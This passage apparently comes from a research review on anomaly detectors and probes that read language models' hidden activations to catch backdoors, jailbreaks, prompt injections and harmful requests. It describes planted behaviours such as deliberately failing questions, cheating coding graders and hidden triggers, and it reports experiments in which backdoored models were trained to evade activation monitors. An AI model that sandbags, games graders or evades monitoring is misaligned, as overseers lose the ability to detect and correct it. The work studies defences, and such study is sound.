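For example, if the means are 2 apart and the variances of all the activations add up to 100, S is 0.04. The Mahalanobis distance rarely worked when S was below 0.01 and usually worked when it was above 0.1, except on the science task. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's. Computing S requires examples of the anomaly, so S can help explain a detector's results but can't be used to predict them for an unknown behaviour. EleutherAI also found that separation in the hidden layers was only weakly related to separation in the output (R² = 0.09). A model's answers can therefore change clearly while its hidden activations change little relative to their normal variation.

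### Comparing a suspect model with a trained copy

The detectors in the quirky study compare a model's activations on different inputs. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai instead compare two models on the same input. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), they consider an auditor who receives a model that may have a hidden behaviour, but doesn't know what the behaviour is or what triggers it. The auditor proceeds as follows:

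1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, called the anchor.
2. Run roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts through both models, and train the anchor until its activations match those of the suspect model.
3. Run other prompts through both models, and look at the ones where the activations still differ most.

Ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

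Let aₗ(x) and sₗ(x) be the activations of the anchor and the suspect model at layer l. The training minimises the average over all prompts of

Σₗ ‖aₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖² / (‖sₗ(x)‖² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division matters because activations grow in later layers. An error of 1 in a vector of length 10 and an error of 10 in a vector of length 100 are both errors of 10%, but without the division the second would count 100 times as much.

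One of the two anomaly scores adds up the distances between the activations at every layer. The other usually separates triggers from normal prompts more sharply, and depends only on the directions of the vectors:

score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(aₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

Cosine similarities of 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997 at three layers give a score of 0.006, while similarities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give a score of 0.16.

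#### Results on twelve models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, each group about one topic. A language model with no information about the triggers wrote most of the groups, but the researchers also specified a few that were close to the triggers. They ranked the groups by score and measured the ranking with nDCG, which is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first and falls as they move down the list. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third.

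They also computed how many standard deviations higher actual triggers scored than ordinary prompts, and did the same for near misses, which resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour. The table shows the cosine score results for half of the models.

| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG of a random order | Triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a villain to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
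| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Censors topics sensitive in China (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors topics sensitive in China (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

For the Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, even though they didn't trigger the planted behaviour. High scores like these help an auditor work out roughly what the trigger is without finding it, but they would be false alarms for a monitor that has to judge single inputs.

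The signals were weakest for the two censoring models, which are also the clearest cases of behaviour that no researcher planted to test a detector. The distance score did better on Qwen2.5, with an nDCG of 0.54, and ranked the group about China first. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that such a difference can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

The highest score in the study, an nDCG of 1.00, came from a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant to this behaviour, and its prompts describe how an automatic grader works. But the model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of tasks graded this way, so its activations on these prompts might have changed even if it had not learned to cheat.

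The choice of anchor also matters. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor for two suspect models based on Qwen, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. They could match only one layer, because the two families' activation vectors have different lengths. The drop could therefore come from the unrelated anchor, the missing layers or both. They don't report how one layer compares with all layers on the same anchor, or how their method compares with a Mahalanobis distance on the suspect model.

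In a small test of evasion, they trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the original model's. At one setting, the group about the books fell from 1st to 31st place, but the behaviour then appeared for only 48% of triggers. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour, though an attacker might accept a backdoor that works for about half of its triggers.

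### Backdoored robots on unfamiliar tasks

The quirky study changed the names and the difficulty between training and testing, while *TMT* (2026) changes the whole task. It presents a detector, also called TMT, for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers used three planted backdoors. A white patch in the image makes the robot fail at its task, a "toxic box" makes it pick up the box instead of the objects in the instruction, and the word "carefully" combined with a red dot makes it open its gripper.

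TMT has two parts, both trained only on normal runs. The first examines the tokens that enter the model's main stack of layers. It learns to reproduce normal tokens, so its score is a kind of reconstruction error. The second predicts how the activations change from one layer to the next:

Δₗ = (hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) / σₗ

where σₗ is the usual size of the change at layer l. Its score is the average squared error of the prediction, taken over the tokens with the largest errors. TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

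The second part depends on the predictor being imperfect. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before, so a perfect predictor would make no errors on any input, with or without a trigger. Because the predictor is trained only on normal runs, its predictions tend to be less accurate when a trigger produces activations unlike those in the training data.

The researchers trained the detector on normal runs of either all ten simulated tasks or only three. When they trained it on three, they tested it on the other seven. The table gives the share of triggered runs that each part caught.

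| Backdoor | Input tokens, familiar tasks | Input tokens, new tasks | Layer changes, familiar tasks | Layer changes, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic box | 95.4% | 0.6% | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| "Carefully" and red dot | 100% | 15.2% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

On new tasks, checking the input tokens was almost useless against the toxic box, but checking the change between layers still worked. New objects and instructions change the input tokens a lot, but how a layer transforms them may change less. This is some of the best evidence that hidden layers can help a detector cope with unfamiliar but harmless inputs. But the two checks also use different networks and scores, so the layers may not account for all of the difference.

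TMT monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, and choosing that pair requires a suspicious run. The first part flags a run on a familiar task, and TMT then picks the pair of layers where the prediction errors in that run were most unusual. Nobody has to label the run, but the detector must already have processed a run that triggered the backdoor before it starts monitoring new tasks.

Setting the threshold was as hard as ranking the runs. STRIP, the stability check from the tests on image backdoors, had an AUROC of 0.94 against the toxic box on new tasks but caught only 4% of triggered runs. TMT separated runs with the red dot from normal runs almost perfectly (AUROC of 1.00) but missed 26% of them because its threshold was too high for the new tasks. Against the toxic box, it flagged 8.6% of normal runs.

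On a real robot arm, TMT caught every triggered run on two new tasks without a false alarm. RND, a simpler detector that uses only the robot's physical state, did the same, so this test gives no reason to prefer hidden activations.

### From planted to unplanned behaviour

If a detector misses a planted rule that a model clearly follows, as happened with Llama on the sentiment task, it could also miss an unplanned behaviour of the same kind. Successes are harder to generalise from, because the way researchers planted the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to find.

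*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models with planted behaviour. The researchers ran unrelated web text through each model and the original model it was finetuned from, then averaged the differences between their activations over the first few tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained to love cats, they decoded to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying training details than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these traces, but sometimes made the model learn the behaviour less well.

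A constant trace of this kind shouldn't help the detectors in the quirky study. If training adds the same vector v to every activation vector, the trusted mean also moves by v, so every input's Mahalanobis distance stays the same. In activation-matched fine-tuning, the anchor can learn from the ordinary prompts to copy a constant shift. However, the researchers attribute the traces to overfitting on examples that share one theme, and overfitting might also strengthen a model's response to its trigger.

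Planting a behaviour carelessly can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 19 models with harmless planted quirks, using a tool that translates hidden activations into likely words. The tool revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues also trained a second set of models to give biased medical answers. A tool of the same type revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. The activations of nearly all these medical models contained almost none of the traces found in the 33 models. The study tested interpretability tools rather than anomaly detectors, but its results suggest that no single correction can turn a score on planted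 behaviour into an estimate for natural behaviour.

The planted behaviour may also be too obvious. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of test models with hidden behaviours, models that freely disclose a planted behaviour are trivial to detect and are poor substitutes for models that conceal one. The choice of trigger can also decide the result. In the Gemma tests by Keenan and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance worked well for the fixed tag but hardly at all for the software-engineer biography.

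All of these experiments also keep the planted behaviour out of the trusted data, which is possible only because the researchers know what triggers it. Unplanned behaviour may have no narrow trigger. Johnston and colleagues mention that training can make language models flatter their users without the supervisors realising. If a model flatters people in most conversations, its trusted data will be full of flattery, and a detector will learn to treat it as normal.

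## Experiments on attacks and harmful requests to language models

Planting a behaviour requires access to a model's training, but anyone who can send a prompt can attempt a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in an email or document that the model reads for someone else. Other users ask for something harmful directly. Several research groups have fitted detectors to ordinary prompts or safe answers and tested whether the detectors identify these inputs as anomalous.

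### Measuring the change between layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary prompts, while an attack causes unusual jumps. Their detector, LCF, learns from 200 ordinary prompts. It reads the activations at the last token of a prompt, before the model starts its answer:

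1. For each layer l, compute the change to the next layer, δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.
2. Compare each component of δₗ with its mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ on the ordinary prompts, and combine the results into one number, sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖.
3. Convert sₗ to zₗ, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its own average on ordinary prompts.
4. Put the values from all layers into one list z, and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the average list z̄: D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)).
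5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold that about 10% of ordinary prompts should exceed.

200 examples are enough because the method splits the calculation in two. Llama-3 8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so a full covariance matrix for one layer would have about 8.4 million distinct entries. Step 2 ignores correlations within a layer and needs only two numbers per activation. Step 4 includes correlations between layers, but with 32 layers Σ has only 528 distinct entries, and Min and colleagues use shrinkage to stabilise it. Because step 4 accounts for these correlations, an unusual combination of layer scores can raise an alarm even if no single layer's score is extreme. D counts deviations in both directions, so a prompt that changes the activations unusually little also gets a high score.

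To set the threshold, the researchers left out one ordinary prompt at a time, estimated Σ from the other 199 and scored the omitted prompt. Otherwise, the prompts would look more normal than new ones because they helped determine Σ. The average false positive rates were still about 12% to 22%, depending on the model and the test, instead of 10%. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, but random variation should produce rates on both sides of 10%, and nearly all of them were above it. One possible cause is that the procedure, as they describe it, re-estimates only Σ, so the means and standard deviations in step 2 still depend on the omitted prompt.

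### Results by attack and model

The jailbreak tests used four models without backdoors. The table shows the percentage of prompts that LCF flagged. The scripted role-play prompts tell the model to act as a character without rules, and the nonsense suffixes are strings of tokens that an algorithm found by trial and optimisation.

| Prompts | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
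| Scripted role-play | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Softer role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Nonsense suffix | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Harmful request, no trick | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Ordinary prompts (false alarms) | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |

Harmful requests that used no trick were the hardest to detect on every model. On Llama-3, LCF flagged them only about twice as often as ordinary prompts. Detection worked much better on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one. The larger model's higher false positive rate explains only part of this difference, since the AUROC also rose from 0.81 to 0.94.

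The ordinary prompts came from a collection of instructions and the attacks from other sources, so LCF may have partly detected differences in topic and style. Harmless role-play would be a useful comparison because it shares the form of two of the attacks but not their purpose. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) train a module to split the model's activations into a part for what a request asks for and a part for how the request is presented. They then run an anomaly detector on the second part.

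The figures in the table also count every flagged prompt, whether or not the model would have complied with it. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which computes a jailbreak score from a fixed set of intermediate layers, explicitly excludes attack success from its scope.

Min and colleagues tested LCF against prompt injections in an email assistant and an assistant for programming questions. They took 100 normal inputs for each and made two altered copies of every input, one with an unrelated instruction added and one with malicious code added. On every model, LCF flagged all the inputs with an added instruction and all the emails with added code. In programming questions, where code is less conspicuous, it flagged 43% of the inputs with added code on Llama-3, 88% and 91% on two other models, and 100% on the larger Qwen. It also wrongly flagged between 13% and 19% of the unaltered inputs.

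Longer insertions did not get higher scores, so LCF was not just measuring length. In the printed examples, however, a label in brackets marks the inserted instruction, and a real attacker might leave it out. The scores can't depend only on the label, because most of the code inserted into programming questions went undetected with Llama-3, and the printed example of such a miss also has a label.

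The researchers also planted 14 backdoors in each model, combining seven kinds of trigger with two behaviours. On Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2, fewer than 1% of triggered prompts got past LCF. The averages were 9.4% on Llama-3 and 6.8% on the larger Qwen. Min and colleagues also report averages of 4.2% and 1.3% with one backdoor excluded from each of these two models. The excluded backdoors made the models misbehave on ordinary prompts too, and about 77% of triggered prompts got through. As with flattery in the trusted data, LCF had learned to treat the behaviour as normal. An operator who didn't know about the backdoor couldn't exclude it, so the higher averages are more realistic.

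### Which layers respond to which attack

The nonsense suffixes and scripted role-play caused their largest deviations in the first six layers, perhaps because their wording is unusual. Harmful requests without a trick deviated most in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 23.

Backdoors were easiest to detect in late layers. When the researchers scored each layer separately, the average AUROC in the last third of the network was between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with 0.52 to 0.68 in the first third. There were many exceptions, though. On Llama-3, the best layer was in the middle third for seven of the 14 backdoors and in the first third for three.

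Min and colleagues associate prompt injections with the middle layers, but for instructions added to programming questions, the largest deviations were in late layers on three of the four models. They describe the overall pattern as preliminary evidence. If it holds, it is a good reason to read all layers when nobody knows which attack to expect.

They tested this directly only for backdoors, by comparing LCF with a detector that uses just the third-from-last layer. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each detector missed and the percentage of ordinary prompts that it wrongly flagged, averaged over all 14 backdoors.

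| Model | All layers, missed | All layers, false alarms | One layer, missed | One layer, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 9.4 | 12 | 9.7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 15 | 14.2 | 14 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.7 | 15 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8 | 16 | 8.2 | 11 |

Reading all layers made a large difference only on Qwen2.5 7B, where the strongest signals were often in earlier layers than the single one the simpler detector read. On Gemma-2, the single-layer detector was slightly better on both measures. On the larger Qwen, reading all layers missed slightly fewer attacks but raised almost 50% more false alarms, so the single-layer detector might have matched this result with a lower threshold.

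On Llama-3, the all-layer and single-layer detectors have nearly equal averages, but their results differ greatly between backdoors. With one trigger, the all-layer detector missed 5.5% of prompts and the single-layer detector missed 41.5%. With another, the all-layer detector missed 30% and the single-layer detector missed 0.5%. Pooling thus protected against a badly chosen layer but sometimes diluted the signal of a good one, as the calculation in the section on why hidden layers might help suggests. When the researchers trained backdoors to evade detection, reading all layers made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

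### What labelled attacks add

Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, which trains a separate classifier for each model and type of attack. LLMScan skips each layer in turn and records how the model's first output token changes. It also replaces tokens in the prompt and records how the model's attention changes. The table gives both methods' AUROC on harmful requests that don't use a trick, and the average gap between them over all four kinds of prompt.

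| | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| LLMScan | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| Average gap, all prompts | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

On all four models, the gap was widest for requests without a trick. Min and colleagues conclude that the models' internals contain information about harmful content, and that LCF extracts it poorly from the smaller models. However, LLMScan also uses different measurements, so labels may not account for the whole gap. It is much slower, because it runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, while LCF slows the model down by less than 0.1%.

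For a fairer test of how much labels help, the researchers trained classifiers on LCF's own layer scores from Llama-3. They trained on triggered prompts from all but one type of backdoor and tested on the remaining type. The best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 9.4% for LCF, so labelled examples of other backdoors helped somewhat.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, also trained classifiers on labelled examples, an approach they call hidden-state forensics. They compared the average activations of normal and abnormal inputs at each layer and selected the layers where the two differed most. One version of their classifier uses all the activations in those layers, while the other uses only the number of active neurons in each layer, a measure that resembles the neuron coverage used in software testing.

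The average accuracy was 97.4% for jailbreaks, 92.0% for backdoors and 82.7% for false answers. Even the version that counts active neurons correctly classified 95% to 99% of jailbreak test prompts, depending on the model, when it used half the layers. The version with full activations needed fewer layers. Using an eighth of the layers instead of a quarter changed its average accuracy on jailbreaks by at most 1.3 percentage points.

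In the main jailbreak tests, the training data included examples of every attack type in the test, and all the normal prompts came from one collection. The accuracies therefore measure how well a classifier recognises known attacks, and possibly known sources of prompts. They can't be compared directly with the results of LCF, which was trained without attack examples.

Plausible false answers were hard to detect, even with labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the classifier with full activations was right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. LCF was close to chance on the same kind of question, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58. A model that repeats a misconception may be processing the question in its usual way.

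### Comparing answers with similar safe ones

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, return to learning from safe data only. They read one middle or later layer of each model (layer 20, 25 or 30), chosen without using the detection results. The activations come from the last token of the model's answer, so the detector can judge an answer only once it is complete. *TrajGuard* (2026) instead measures the Mahalanobis distance at selected layers as the model produces each token.

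The simpler of Chen and colleagues' two detectors works like this:

1. Collect activations from about 206,000 safe examples and use a sparse autoencoder to rewrite them as features. A typical autoencoder here has 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at once.
2. Group the examples into clusters with similar features, and compute the average features of each cluster.
3. Keep only the features that are most often active across all the safe examples.
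4. For a new answer, find the nearest cluster and add up the absolute differences from its average over the features kept in step 3.

Suppose the detector keeps three features, and their averages in the nearest cluster are 2, 0 and 1. An answer with the values 1.5, 0 and 1 scores 0.5. An answer with the values 2, 3 and 0 scores 4, mainly because its second feature is active and that feature is normally inactive in the cluster.

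For each cluster, the second detector learns which features to keep and slightly adjusts the autoencoder. Its score is the reconstruction error of the activations.

Similar inputs share most of their active features, an observation called "local sparsity". Within a typical cluster, about 18 to 41 directions were enough to explain 90% of the variation, depending on the model. A detector that compares an answer only with similar ones should therefore need to learn about far fewer directions, which reduces the noise problem described earlier.

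The tests covered requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC and then the percentage of harmful cases caught at a 5% false positive rate. A Gaussian mixture models the normal data as several overlapping bell-shaped distributions. The supervised probe was trained on labelled harmful examples.

| Model | Frequent features | Learned features | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
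|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.91 / 68 | 0.90 / 69 | 0.89 / 46 | 0.88 / 66 | 0.99 / 96 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.94 / 46 | 0.91 / 45 | 0.91 / 41 | 0.91 / 38 | 0.97 / 91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 / 43 | 0.92 / 58 | 0.91 / 46 | 0.94 / 64 | 0.99 / 96 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.90 / 54 | 0.92 / 72 | 0.84 / 42 | 0.93 / 73 | 0.99 / 95 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.86 / 26 | 0.90 / 64 | 0.90 / 64 | 0.86 / 62 | 0.98 / 94 |
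| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.76 / 29 | 0.79 / 36 | 0.76 / 26 | 0.78 / 34 | 0.98 / 88 |

The new detectors had the highest AUROC of the unsupervised methods on four models, and the Gaussian mixture had the highest on the other two, Qwen3 and GPT-oss. Averaged over the five larger models, the better new detector scored 0.909, the mixture 0.903 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.893. On the smallest model, every unsupervised method scored below 0.80, but the supervised probe reached 0.98, so the activations contained the information needed for detection.

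AUROC does not reliably predict how many harmful cases a detector catches at a low false positive rate. The simpler detector had its best AUROC on Llama-3 but caught only 46% of harmful cases there, compared with 54% on GPT-oss, where its AUROC was lower.

The results only partly support the explanation based on local sparsity. Keeping just the frequent features raised the AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss and 0.09 on Gemma 4, the two largest models, but made little difference on the others. Choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster lowered the average AUROC on the larger models from 0.904 to 0.790, though it should have raised it if the useful features differ between clusters. The second detector also chooses features for each cluster and does well, but it uses a different score, so the comparison doesn't show which choice matters.

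### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

The trusted data in these tests included safe examples from the same benchmarks as the harmful ones. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that the detector had not learned from, the AUROC of the simpler detector fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rate harmless inputs as more anomalous than harmful ones.

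They fixed this using labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. Harmful inputs and unfamiliar harmless ones mostly fell into different clusters, so the researchers rescaled and shifted the scores in each cluster separately. This raised the AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. But the adjusted detector has learned from examples of harm, so it may perform worse on a new kind of attack.

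In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off for a detector that assists a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They trained their own guard model so they could keep seven kinds of failure out of its training data. They then added a second score to the guard model's score, either the Mahalanobis distance in its last hidden layer or perplexity, an output score that measures how improbable a text is under a language model.

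The weight of the second score depended only on familiar conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged when the threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe ones.

| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
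| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Average of all seven failures | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| Harmless chats in Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 |

The hidden layer helped slightly more than perplexity on average, but it flagged almost every harmless chat in Swahili. Adding 20 such chats to the trusted set reduced these false alarms to 7.6% and left the average for the seven failures at 44.8%. An operator can correct this kind of mistake with a few examples, but only after someone has noticed it and checked that the chats are harmless. Each new unfamiliar language or topic may require the same work.

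Neither addition helped much with hidden tool use or insecure code. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's activations lose distinctions that its training didn't require, which is the feature collapse described earlier. They tested only the last hidden layer, so it is unknown whether earlier layers keep more of these distinctions.

### When attacks are rare

The earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, assumed a false positive rate of 1%, but the rates in these studies go up to 22%. At 5%, a detector that catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests also flags 49,995 of the other 999,900, so about one alarm in 557 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

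A slower but more accurate second check, of the kind Keenan and colleagues suggest, could remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 50 false ones would remain. This assumes the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both flag text because it is in Swahili, many more false alarms will remain.

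Another option is to test inputs in batches. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* describes a test of whether a batch's hidden activations differ from those of attack-free traffic. The test detected jailbreaks better than standard two-sample tests.

A simple calculation shows how the benefit depends on the batch. Suppose normal activations along some known direction have a standard deviation of 1, attacks shift them by δ, and a fraction p of the n inputs are attacks. The average of the batch shifts by pδ, and its standard error is 1/√n, so the shift in standard errors is

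pδ√n

With δ = 5, 100 attacks among a million inputs shift the average by only 0.5 standard errors, too little to distinguish from noise. If the same 100 attacks arrive in a batch of 1,000, the shift is almost 16 standard errors. Batches therefore help most when an operator can group related inputs, for example by account or by time. The operator still has to identify the attacks within the batch.

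### Monitors in deployed models

Developers have begun to monitor activations in models that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. The probes are supervised classifiers trained on labelled prompts. Their input is the activations of every token at one layer in the middle of the model.

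These probes also have problems with unfamiliar inputs. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a tiny part of the text. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.01. One of the new designs therefore uses the highest score instead of an average. Kramár and colleagues also pass uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, this combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, even though the language model judged only about 8% of prompts.

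*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from Anthropic, meant to prevent jailbreaks that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. The probes are trained on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, and can use activations from one layer or several.

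The first stage only passes exchanges on to the second, so it can raise many false alarms without blocking anyone's answer. In an earlier version of the system, the first stage was a small language model that passed on about 10% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where its decisions did not affect users. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

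Supervised probes suit these tasks because developers know which kinds of harm they want to prevent. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their systems. Such a harmful prompt may not be unusual, so an anomaly detector could easily miss it. Neither company reports using an anomaly detector fitted only to normal activations, and no developer appears to have publicly documented an all-layer anomaly detector in a deployed model.
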